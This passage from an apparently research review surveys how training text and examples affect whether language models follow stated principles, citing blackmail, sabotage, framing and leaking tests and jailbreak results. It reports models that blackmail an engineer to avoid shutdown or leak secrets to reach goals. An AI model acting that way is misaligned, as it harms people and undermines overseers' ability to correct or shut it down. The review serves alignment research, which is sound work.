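The result on policy misuse fits the idea of explanation somewhat better, since subrules of equal length helped less. A hotel assistant under pressure to sell suites could justify not mentioning a cheaper room on the grounds that silence deceives nobody. A subrule about mentioning cheaper rooms rules out that omission but not others, such as silence about a resort fee. The reason that guests need accurate information to decide how to spend their money covers both. It also connects the rule with the pressure to sell, much as some documents in the work on learning from books connected different topics.

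Some reasons, however, may have prohibited the misuse more or less directly. The spec for the main company email experiment contained an argument against letting the ends justify the means, which is close to an instruction not to excuse harm. Li and colleagues likewise describe explanations of why rules exist and why a model should follow them. Text of this kind works partly as a rule about how to read the other rules.

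To separate the two accounts, researchers could give two models the same safety rules but different reasons for them. The two sets of reasons should be equally long and plausible but imply different conduct in cases the rules do not cover. Unlike the cheese specs, they should not state a general value that settles those cases outright. If the models then behaved differently in just those cases, they would have to be using the reasons to interpret the rules. If they behaved alike, reasons would seem to help more in the way that any other new material about a rule does.

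## How much principle-stating text it takes

Published corpora of principle-stating text range from about 14 million tokens to several billion. A larger corpus usually differs from a smaller one in more than size. It may contain a different mix of documents, make up a larger share of the training run, or keep the model training for longer. To measure the effect of amount alone, researchers would have to train on random subsets of one corpus and fill the rest of each run with unrelated text. Most studies do not do this, so their results may also reflect these other differences.

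The experiments in this section concern norms rather than isolated facts. Most test what a model does, or says it would do, when it could gain by behaving badly.

### Anthropic's document corpora

The most detailed figures come from Kutasov and colleagues, who wanted to stop Claude models from doing harm when it would serve the models' own goals. In their main test, which resembles the company email scenario from the work on model spec midtraining, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In related tests, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

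The researchers suspected that in such situations the model relies on what it learned about AI characters in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Their first experiment therefore tried to change what the model expects of AI characters in general. They had a pretrained model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat transcripts. This model misbehaved clearly less often than a model that was only fine-tuned, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail or the other behaviours tested.

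The blackmail rate fell as the corpus grew, up to 350 million tokens. A diverse set of documents about the constitution, with some stories, totalled over 300 million tokens and cut the rate from over 60% to 25%. The best mixture, which put more emphasis on stories, cut it from 65% to 19%. The models tested had gone through light fine-tuning but not yet reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that a few hundred million tokens of such text can improve adherence in a difficult test. It is weaker evidence about how much of the improvement came from the amount of text, because the smaller corpora were not random subsets of the larger ones and had a slightly different mix of documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect this difference to have had a noticeable effect, but another of their results gives some reason to doubt that. When they added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens)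 to their existing corpora, blackmail and other misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories narrated the thoughts of AI characters as they set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. If 30 million tokens of one kind of text can have this effect, small differences in the mix could explain part of the curve.

The kind of document mattered in other comparisons too. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Documents claiming that an AI which follows the constitution in one respect follows it in others were not among the most effective.

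The baseline is also a problem because it skipped the document stage, so the models that saw more principle-stating text had more training overall.

### Producing so much text from one document

A language model that gets the same request thousands of times will write many near-copies of the same text. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude work in layers:

1. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
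2. It split each type into subtypes, for example a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. This gave several thousand subtypes.
3. With the whole constitution in view, it drafted documents for each subtype, sometimes several at once so that it could make them differ.
4. A new instance of Claude compared each draft with the constitution and rewrote it.
5. Claude scored the results for consistency with the constitution, and the researchers used the scores to filter out weak documents.

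For a rule against deceiving users, the document type might be a trade magazine and the subtype a column by a hotelier who distrusts automation. The column could be hostile, since the instructions called for a range of tones, including criticism of the constitution. But any quotes from Claude had to fit the constitution. The instructions also ruled out invented facts about the outside world, because the model might learn them as true.

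Claude was instructed to quote the constitution directly where that would be natural, as in a blog post about it but not in a science fiction story. The corpus therefore combines varied documents with some exact repetition. Claude probably quoted some sentences much more often than others, so a few lines may appear word for word many times while others hardly appear at all.

Even a layered process produces repetitive text. The instructions banned common names, such as Chen and Sarah, to reduce repetition. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, adapted the process for a smaller corpus and found that a third of the system prompts in their example conversations opened with "Deployment context:". They removed most of these labels and several other stock phrases. The token count of a synthetic corpus therefore overstates how much distinct text it contains, and the gap probably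 widens as the corpus grows.

### Documents compared with chats

The amount of text a developer needs also depends on its format. Kutasov and colleagues took several sets of documents and had Claude write a question for each document that the document, lightly reworded, could answer. They trained some models on the documents and others on the resulting chats. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it. They also did slightly better on open-ended questions about values, but the gap was smaller.

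Kutasov and colleagues point out that models acquire most of their knowledge from documents, and they also suggest a risk specific to chats. A model trained on chats about a constitution it has never read about may learn the content, but it may also learn that the assistant invents answers about this subject.

The experiment did not test this explanation, though it is plausible. Part of the difference may come from which words the model learns to predict, since Slocum and colleagues found no disadvantage for chats when the model was also trained on the user's words. The comparison is also better evidence about recall than about adherence, since the clearest differences were on factual questions about the constitution.

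### How the corpus compares with the constitution

The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution has 28,977 words, or about 34,000 tokens by Lowet and Kurzeja's count. Rounding this up to 35,000 gives:

300,000,000 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 8,600

Anthropic's corpus was thus about 8,600 times as long as the constitution. The same calculation for other corpora gives:

| Corpus | Tokens | Length relative to a 35,000-token constitution |
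|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first set of stories | 14 million | 400 times |
| Stories that Anthropic added later | 30 million | About 860 times |
| Lowet and Kurzeja's constitutional corpus | 45 million | About 1,300 times |
| Anthropic's diverse corpus | Over 300 million | About 8,600 times or more |
| Largest corpus on Anthropic's curve | 350 million | 10,000 times |

These ratios give only a rough sense of scale, because Anthropic's corpus may be based on a different version of the constitution. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, two months before the current constitution. Versions can differ greatly in length. The list of principles in Anthropic's 2022 paper had fewer than 350 words, according to *Living constitutions* (2026). A corpus of 300 million tokens would be more than 700,000 times as long as that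 list.

The ratio also compares lengths, so it does not mean that Anthropic showed the model its constitution 8,600 times. Most of the documents deal with one small part of the constitution, and many of the stories never mention it.

Estimating exposures per principle requires further assumptions. The 12,000 added stories averaged 2,500 tokens. If all documents were that length, the 300-million-token corpus would contain about 120,000 of them. Lowet and Kurzeja drew 40 principles from the constitution for their example conversations. If Anthropic's documents were spread evenly over 40 principles, each principle would get about 3,000. Real coverage is certainly less even, and one document can illustrate several principles, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

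The number of passes also matters. Lowet and Kurzeja trained on their constitutional corpus 16 times, for a total of about 720 million tokens. Although their corpus is much smaller than the largest of Anthropic's, this is about twice as many tokens as a single pass over that one.

### Adding documents early or late

Tice and colleagues used far more text because they started with pretraining. They had language models write almost 15 million documents based on 2,671 of their two-choice test questions, including news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. For each question, the models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose the aligned action, and about as many in which it chose the misaligned one. The documents also explained why the AI rejected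 the alternative.

The researchers wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, taken from textbooks, so they could test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

They then trained their models on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. Two of the models also received synthetic documents, 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, or about 1% of each stage. For another model, the researchers instead filtered out most existing writing about AI. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

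| Change to the training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Equal amounts of text about aligned and misaligned AI had very different effects, so the amount alone cannot explain the results. The documents about aligned AI helped just as much on the textbook questions, which is encouraging, although those questions had the same format and covered similar risks. The documents about misaligned AI may have changed little because the web already contains so much similar writing.

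Tice and colleagues also tested whether the documents had to be present from the start. One model was trained on them only during midtraining. Another was trained on them only in an extra final stage, which made up the last 1% of its training and was half documents and half ordinary midtraining text. Each of these models was trained on about 500 million tokens of documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the model that had them throughout.

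Before post-training, documents had a larger effect the later they were introduced. After post-training, the pattern was less clear. The model trained on documents throughout did best, with 13.2% misaligned choices, but the model trained on them only at the very end was close behind, with 15.2%, despite having one-eleventh as much of this text.

Tice and colleagues changed the timing and the amount of text together, so their result does not show that 500 million tokens is enough in general. Late documents have an advantage because the model has less time to forget them. Giving models different amounts of text at the same late stage would better test the effect of amount. The researchers also trained each model only once, so a difference of two points could be due to chance.

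The larger amount may also have reduced general ability more. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% without documents, 47% for both models that received them late, and 45% for the model that received them throughout. These differences could be partly due to chance.

### Equal amounts of other text

OpenAI suggests that the 340 million tokens in its own test of these documents may have been too few. Size can't fully explain its weak results, because Anthropic's corpora were about as large. Unlike Anthropic's documents, OpenAI's did not explain a constitution. OpenAI's model also went through extensive reasoning training, whereas Anthropic's main figures come from models with only light fine-tuning.

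In OpenAI's chat tests, the models trained on documents about aligned AI and on documents about misaligned AI both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. They did substantially better on two tests, one about blackmail and one about concern for human well-being, and the model trained on documents about misaligned AI did best on the well-being test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment a more prominent subject for the model, however the AI in them behaved. Tice and colleagues found something similar after post-training, when the model that had seen documents about misaligned AI throughout chose the misaligned action less often than the model without documents.

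A large corpus about a constitution might therefore help partly because it contains a lot of writing about AI and ethics, and not because of the particular principles it describes. It might even help because further training on synthetic text changes the model in some unrelated way. Comparing the model with one trained without the document stage cannot rule out either explanation.

Lowet and Kurzeja addressed the second possibility with a control corpus. Their constitutional corpus contained about 18,000 documents, mostly stories about AI characters, with some conversations in which an assistant advises a user facing a dilemma. They wrote an equally large control corpus using almost the same process, but based it on an invented handbook about careful work, with sections such as "Mistakes and spoiled work". The handbook did not cover ethics or AI systems, although the stories based on it still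 had AI characters. After filtering, neither corpus mentioned Claude or Anthropic, and the stories did not mention the document they were based on. The constitutional corpus therefore mostly illustrated principles without naming their source.

The researchers kept the model's 4 billion weights fixed and trained two kinds of small addition to the model. One, called a LoRA, adds a slight adjustment to some of those weights. The other, which they call a ReLU steer, pushes the model's internal activity in a learned direction, more strongly for some tokens than for others. They trained most of these additions on a base model and then attached them to the finished assistant made from it.

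In another version of the company email test, the assistant could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. The table gives the share of responses in which it did so, averaged over three training runs:

| Training text | With a LoRA | With a ReLU steer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 39% |
| Careful work | 41% | 15% |
| Constitution | 2% | 2% |

The LoRA results support the view that the text's content matters. The constitutional text almost eliminated leaking, while an equal amount of text about careful work did not reduce it.

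The ReLU results are less clear, because text about careful work produced nearly two-thirds of the reduction. This may have little to do with values. The test counts a leak only if the model carries it out with its email tool, so a model that handles tools badly may leak less simply because it gets less done. The careful-work steer lowered the score on a standard tool-use test from 78% to 45%, while the careful-work LoRA lowered it by only 4 to 13 points. The constitutional steer lowered the score almost as much as the careful-work steer, so some of its success could have the same cause.

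One set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with harmful requests, succeeded 56% of the time against the unmodified assistant. The rate fell to about 3% with the constitutional LoRA and rose above 90% with the careful-work LoRA. However, both LoRAs improved resistance to requests reworded to ask how people did something in the past.

The first of these results suggests that training on harmless synthetic text can itself weaken a model's safeguards. When it does, the constitutional content has to make up for this damage before any benefit is visible, so a comparison with the unmodified model would understate the content's effect.

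The control is imperfect because the two corpora were the same size, but the constitutional runs went through theirs 16 times and the careful-work runs stopped earlier. The researchers decided when to stop training by how well each model predicted constitutional documents. The careful-work text had large side effects, so its training was probably not too short to matter, but those effects do not show what 16 passes would have done.

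The control also doesn't rule out the first possibility, because the careful-work corpus excluded ethics. The comparison therefore shows at most that ethical content made a difference. Equally long documents about another sensible ethical code might have reduced leaking just as much. Testing that would require a second constitution that matches Claude's on most points but recommends different conduct in some test cases.

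### Changing the amount with a matched control

Baines and colleagues varied the amount more systematically, training models on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens about their invented trading charter and comparing them with models trained on equal amounts of unrelated text. More documents generally led models to follow the charter more often, but the improvement was weak. A model with 4 billion weights showed no effect at any amount they tried on it, up to 50 million tokens.

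Lowet and Kurzeja's model was about the same size, yet it behaved very differently after training on 45 million tokens. This may be partly because it saw that text 16 times. Its rules were also much more familiar than the charter's. The charter awards a trading run according to details such as how many runs a crew has already had that year, which a model has to learn from scratch. A finished assistant already knows a good deal about why it should not leak someone's secrets, so the documents may mainly have strengthened existing conduct. If so, the amount of text a developer needs will depend heavily on how far a principle departs from what the model already does.

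## Varying the examples in fine-tuning

A developer can also teach a principle by example. The hotel assistant might train on ten thousand conversations in which it names the cheap room when a guest asks for one. If the conversations are all alike, the model could learn a habit about room prices and nothing about honesty. A few hundred conversations about refunds, allergies and noisy rooms might teach it more about honesty, because that is the main thing they have in common.

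Most experiments on varying the examples test whether a model follows norms, such as refusing harmful requests. The rest test reasoning problems and general question answering. Few of the experiments change only the variety of the examples, so the quality of the answers often explains part of the result.

### Refusals in scenarios like the test

Besides training on documents about the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 directly on situations like those it had failed. They measured its average rate of misconduct in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, which started at 22%.

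The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests. In each, the assistant has a strong goal and discovers an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. A language model then removed the transcripts in which the assistant acted unethically, leaving about 10,000 (30 million tokens). Training on these reduced misconduct only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the model that scored answers in Anthropic's reinforcement learning reduced misconduct even less, probably because that model also scored such situations poorly.

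Changing the assistant's responses helped much more. The researchers added an instruction to the system prompt while Claude wrote the responses, then deleted it before training. The best instruction told Claude to admit uncertainty, be transparent, object openly to unjust rules and leave the final decision to humans. Training on these responses cut misconduct to about 3%.

The assistant declined to misbehave in both sets but explained itself differently. In one original response, an assistant that assesses damaged boats mostly discusses its goals of safety and speed, then briefly rules out sabotaging a competitor. In a response written under the best instruction, an assistant that could falsify performance data lists its obligations, calls the performance measure unfair, and looks for a proper way to object. These explanations appeared in the visible replies because the datasets contained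 no hidden reasoning.

The difference remained when the researchers cut each dataset they rechecked to 8,000 transcripts. Nearly tripling the better dataset, to 85 million tokens, reduced misconduct from about 3% to about 1%. More examples helped, but improving the responses had already produced most of the reduction.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

When the training examples closely resemble the test, a good score is weak evidence of how the model will behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore made a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a number, asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests ways to speed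 up approval instead.

| Added training examples | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, original responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses that reason about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of scenarios and responses | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest test-like dataset, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on it also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on test-like scenarios and almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on test-like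 scenarios. This is weaker evidence, because the two models differ in many other ways.

The process for writing the advice data was designed to produce variety. Claude derived principles from the constitution, proposed several types of prompt for each principle, and wrote a scenario for each type. It revised the prompts to make them more natural and less alike, for example by changing system prompts that began with "You are" and messages in which users introduced themselves by name. Claude then responded to each prompt with part of the constitution in its system prompt. Finally, a new instance of Claude rewrote the response to fit the relevant section of the constitution more closely.

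Kutasov and colleagues repeated the experiment without some of these steps. When they skipped revising the prompts, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewrite of the responses, it was 19%, little better than with no added training.

The unfamiliar setting alone can't explain why the advice data worked, since the same kind of conversation did little without the rewrite. Three million tokens of advice without the rewrite also did much worse than 30 million tokens of test-like scenarios with well-reasoned responses. Kutasov and colleagues do not report results for test-like scenarios with responses rewritten in the same way. Far fewer than 85 million tokens of such data might reduce misconduct to 1%, although the improvement might still transfer less well to other situations.

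### The same requests with different answers

Researchers can isolate the effect of the answers by keeping the requests fixed. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 500 harmful requests. In one version of the data, every answer was the same short refusal. In another, the answers included reasoning from a detailed set of safety rules, and in a third, they included reasoning from brief principles and example cases.

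They then tried two kinds of jailbreak on both models. Reasoning from cases gave better protection than reasoning from detailed rules in all four comparisons, and it reduced helpfulness less. The short refusal, repeated 500 times in training, gave the best protection in three of the four, but it also made the models refuse many harmless requests. A developer who tested only harmful requests would miss this and could easily conclude that the repetition had worked well.

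The loss covers only the answer, which helps explain this. If the answers keep reusing the same phrases, varied requests do not give the model varied text to predict, as *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) points out. Models trained on such repetitive answers also tended to refuse harmless requests. Adding more data of the same kind may not help. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on the reasons for refusing made fewer false refusals than models trained on refusal statements at every training set size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

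### How many versions of each situation

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a project from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, provides further evidence that chat examples can change how a model acts with tools. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights wrote its own training examples from a model spec based partly on Claude's constitution. For each of 935 starting situations, the model wrote up to eight pairs of prompts, each time with a randomly chosen section of the spec in view. The two prompts in a pair differed in one fact that changed the right answer, such as whether someone had authorised an action.

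The model then answered each prompt 16 times with access to the spec, and the researchers kept the answer that scored best against the spec and a checklist for that prompt. They fine-tuned the model on these answers, leaving out the spec. All the training examples were single exchanges, but the main tests required the model to act over many steps. These tests included the company email test and AgentHarm, which measured how far the model carried out harmful requests using tools.

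| Pairs of prompts per situation | Harmful actions in the email test | AgentHarm harm score |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 79.1% | 22.6 |
| 1 | 9.8% | 16.0 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 16.3 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 15.9 |
| 8 | 3.8% | 14.8 |

Training on one pair per situation, or roughly 1,800 prompts, produced most of the improvement. Two pairs did better on the email test, but more than two brought no further gain there. Each smaller dataset was part of the next larger one, so these figures show the effect of amount more clearly than most, though the models with more examples also trained for longer. Every dataset used the same 935 situations, so 14,000 prompts about several thousand situations might have done better than 14,000 about 935.

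Harder and more carefully constructed examples seem to have helped. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had the same model write about 15,000 prompts from the same list of topics, but without the starting situations or pairs. Training on these, with answers that reasoned from the spec, left harmful actions at 11.6%. Part of the difference may come from the answers, since the researchers sampled only one for each of these prompts. The type of spec mattered less. A spec that added subrules did about as well as one that added reasons, unlike in the work on model spec midtraining, and both did better than a list of titles.

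Much of the improvement depended on the model reasoning before it acted. When the researchers turned reasoning off during testing, harmful actions rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, compared with 84.0% for the original model without reasoning. The examples seem to have taught the model to think through dilemmas more than to respond to them automatically.

Many examples in a large safety dataset may also add little. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 examples chosen from a set of 40,000 gave comparable protection against harmful requests. Two other selection methods needed 5,616 and 21,566 examples for similar results. Choosing examples well can therefore replace a lot of data, but this result doesn't show that the chosen examples were more varied.

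### Varying the setting in reinforcement learning

Varying the details around a request can matter even when the request stays the same. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by taking the base model of Claude Sonnet 4, doing some initial fine-tuning, and then training it with reinforcement learning. Their original training tasks covered many topics, but most were a harmful request or jailbreak with a short system prompt or none. For some of the tasks, they added descriptions of tools and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts were meant to describe circumstances in which helping would be acceptable. They left the user's messages unchanged, and the tools were never useful for the task.

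Adding the altered tasks to the training mixture made scores on the misconduct tests improve faster. The effect was small but statistically significant. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to behave well in plain chats but did not treat a prompt full of tools as the same kind of situation. The researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

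OpenAI's evidence on varying the subject matter is less clear. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 areas including health, law and engineering. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits. It then did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations than a model trained with the same amount of computation.

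A model whose added conversations were all about health improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, which suggests that the gains did not depend on covering many areas. Training without health and science conversations also improved results on health evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not compare the broad and narrow versions on the same set of tests, so a wider range of areas may still help. Health conversations can also vary a great deal.

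The reward had a much clearer effect. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations with the original reward, but on none when the researchers kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead. Varied situations therefore did little unless the grader rewarded the intended conduct, much as Anthropic's advice conversations did little without well-written responses. The trained model also refused more often in everyday chats, 2.7% of the time compared with 1.5%.

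### Teaching a model to ignore irrelevant wording

A model may refuse a harmful request when it is stated plainly but comply when it is part of a role-play. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind paper (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), treats this as a failure to act the same way when irrelevant wording changes. It also treats sycophancy this way, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user prefers another.

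Their main method is a form of supervised fine-tuning that earlier researchers had developed:

1. They take a plain prompt and record the model's answer.
2. They wrap the prompt in extra text, such as a role-play or a user's opinion.
3. They train the model to give its original answer to the wrapped prompt.

The first method uses the usual fine-tuning loss and varies the requests while keeping the target answer the same. A second method instead trains the model's internal activity on the wrapped prompt to resemble the original model's activity on the plain prompt, for the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

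For the jailbreak experiments, the researchers used between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model, and trained on the answers for one pass. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, including two tests of harmless requests that look harmful:

| Test | Before | Training on answers | Training on internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
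| Jailbreaks that succeeded, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |
| Questions without sycophancy | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Training on answers made the model much harder to jailbreak, including with some jailbreaks it had not seen in training. It also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. This is unsurprising because every target answer was a refusal: the researchers kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests would reduce these refusals. The two tests of harmless requests had only 86 and 105 prompts.

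In a related technique, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on examples in which the system prompt contained an instruction to stop at nothing, but the responses were well behaved. This reduced misconduct further, presumably because the model learned to behave well despite the pressure.

Consistency training can spread good conduct to new wordings, but if the model handles the plain request badly, the method will make it behave badly more consistently. Irpan and colleagues also note that a model could learn to ignore too much. When a hotel guest claims to be the manager, the assistant should still tell the truth, but proof of authorisation may change which records it can share. Zhang and colleagues' prompt pairs could help, since they teach a model which details should change its answer. Training on both kinds of example seems sensible, but these studies did not test the combination.

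### Many passes over a few demonstrations

Instead of writing more examples, a developer can train on the same ones again. This works surprisingly well for reasoning problems. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on long written solutions, mostly to problems in mathematics, coding and following instructions. They kept the number of training steps at 51,200 and changed how many different examples filled them. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions:

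| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo was more than twice as accurate after 128 passes over 400 examples as after one pass over 51,200. The gains stopped once the model could predict almost every token of its training answers, and the smaller Qwen model then got steadily worse. Repetition did not cause extra forgetting on a general knowledge test, but the models became worse at predicting new solutions of the same kind.

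Part of the gain came from Olmo learning to finish its answers within the length limit. It finished only 24% of them after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer also worked about as well as training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, but they regard the cause as an open problem.

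These findings probably apply only partly to norms. Repetition might help a model acquire a format, such as considering who could be harmed before it answers, or express a value that it already understands well. But when demonstrations fit several rules, repeating them does not show which rule the developer meant. The content of the examples also matters for norms in a way that it apparently did not for these reasoning skills. A model can still learn to work step by step from a wrong solution, but a demonstration of blackmail teaches it the wrong conduct. In the trading experiment by Baines and colleagues, a small share of contrary demonstrations changed the model's behaviour.

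The tests also differ. Kopiczko and colleagues tested models on new problems that required much the same skill as the training examples, while tests of adherence often place the model in a very different situation. A better comparison would keep the number of training steps fixed, teach a norm with either a few demonstrations repeated many times or many different ones, and then test the model in situations very different from those in either set.

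The closest evidence about norms comes from training on documents rather than demonstrations. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained a model on 500 million tokens by repeating a 219-million-token safety corpus, then gave it further training that tends to weaken refusals. Its refusals on one set of harmful requests fell by 7.2 percentage points. The drop was 7.9 points for a model that saw the corpus only once and 11.8 points for one trained on ordinary web text instead. Repeating the corpus therefore added little, but the corpus was already large, so this result does not show how much repetition would help with 400 conversations.

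### Examples from several generator models

Developers often use a single language model to write all their examples, which may then share that model's habits. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested whether using several models helps. They had either one Llama model or four models from different developers answer about 15,000 general questions. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on each set of answers.

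Fine-tuning on answers from several models kept the output more varied. Text from the version trained on four models' answers was slightly less predictable to the original 8-billion-parameter model than text from the version trained on one model's answers. Training on four models' answers also left both Llama models better at predicting human writing.

Fine-tuning on these harmless questions weakened the models' safeguards, as such training often does, and the effect depended on the size of the generators. Using only one small generator seemed especially risky. Of the jailbroken responses from the 8-billion-weight models that were both harmful and well written, 36.3% came from the version trained on one generator, compared with the 25% expected if the four versions tested had contributed equally. For the 70-billion-weight model, the share of such responses rose with generator size when four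 generators were used, but fell from small to medium generators when only one was used.

Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models from different developers may have conflicting safety habits, so their combined answers teach a less coherent policy. They cannot separate the effect of variety from other differences between the models that generated the answers. Their examples also did not teach a norm, and the experiment measured how well existing safeguards survive unrelated training.

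The model that writes the training answers can also affect the abilities of the model being trained. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own answers and on answers from older models. In the sycophancy training, answers from GPT-3.5 reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 90.3% to 66.4%, while its own answers left accuracy at 89.1%. In the jailbreak training, answers from the more recent Gemini 2.0 Flash did much less damage, and the trained model answered more harmless requests than it did after training on its own answers.

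To get the variety of several generators without their conflicting habits, a developer could have one model rewrite every answer to follow the same specification. The final step of Anthropic's process for writing advice data is similar, although Kutasov and colleagues used it on answers that Claude had written.

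## What survives contrary examples and later training

Developers keep training a model after it has learned a principle, for example to write code, solve problems or work for a particular business. Some of this training can reward conduct the principle forbids. Whether the principle survives seems to depend heavily on whether later training supports it, contradicts it or does neither. Most of the evidence concerns norms rather than facts, though the clearest experiment uses an invented norm.

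### A choice that two rules settle the same way

Baines and colleagues designed their trading world, Dispatch, to control exactly what the demonstrations reveal. Under its charter, a crew qualifies for a trading run if it is skilled enough, has completed fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run needs. Among qualifying crews, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then the one with the most deferrals that quarter, then the one with the lowest registry rank. The competing rule is to hire the crew with the lowest total quote.

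One of the demonstrations concerns a five-day run that needs three sailors and a skill of at least 4. Kest quotes a fixed fee of 40 coins, 20 coins per sailor per day, and a supplement of 65, which comes to 40 + 20 × 3 × 5 + 65 = 405. The five bids are:

| Crew | Skill | Total quote |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

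Kest is the only crew with enough skill and also the cheapest, so Kest is the right choice under both rules. The assistant replies with a single line assigning the run to Kest and gives no reason. If Kest's fixed fee were 400 coins, the total would be 765, or 1.5 times Uvara's quote, which is about the average price difference in the tests. Kest would still be the right choice under the charter, but a clerk trying to save money would pick Uvara.

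The main model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion weights. It trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, made up of about 47.5 million tokens of distinct documents shown four times. These were mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text.

As described earlier, this model followed the charter 90% of the time after demonstrations that fitted both rules, but only 13% of the time when 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) favoured the cheaper crew. A control model trained on ordinary text instead of the documents fell from 37% to 5%, so the documents still made some difference.

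Percentages near 0 and 100 can be misleading, so odds are a better measure of how much of the effect remained. After ambiguous demonstrations, the odds of choosing the charter's crew over the cheapest were 90 to 7 with the documents and 37 to 55 without them, so the documents multiplied the odds by about 19. After the contrary demonstrations, the documents multiplied the odds by only about 3.

The contrary examples made up two per cent of the demonstrations, but only they gave evidence about which rule to follow, since the other 8,028 fitted both. Each contrary example probably also changed the weights more than an ambiguous one did, because a model trained on the charter would assign its answer a low probability.

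In the reverse experiment, a model trained on documents about clerks who minimise cost chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after ambiguous demonstrations. When 2% of the demonstrations favoured the charter, that fell to 46%. The model chose the charter's crew 38% of the time after these mixed demonstrations, compared with 77% for the control model. This was the only case in which Baines and colleagues saw training on documents make a model significantly more resistant to contrary examples, and the smaller models did not show the effect.

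### More documents or better demonstrations

The researchers also varied the number of charter documents along with the demonstrations. The table shows how often models chose the charter's crew when the two rules conflicted:

| Model | Tokens about the charter | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour the cheaper crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | None | 43% | 85% | 10% |
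| | 5 million | 48% | 81% | 5% |
| | 50 million | 62% | 89% | 8% |
| | 190 million | 75% | 91% | 5% |
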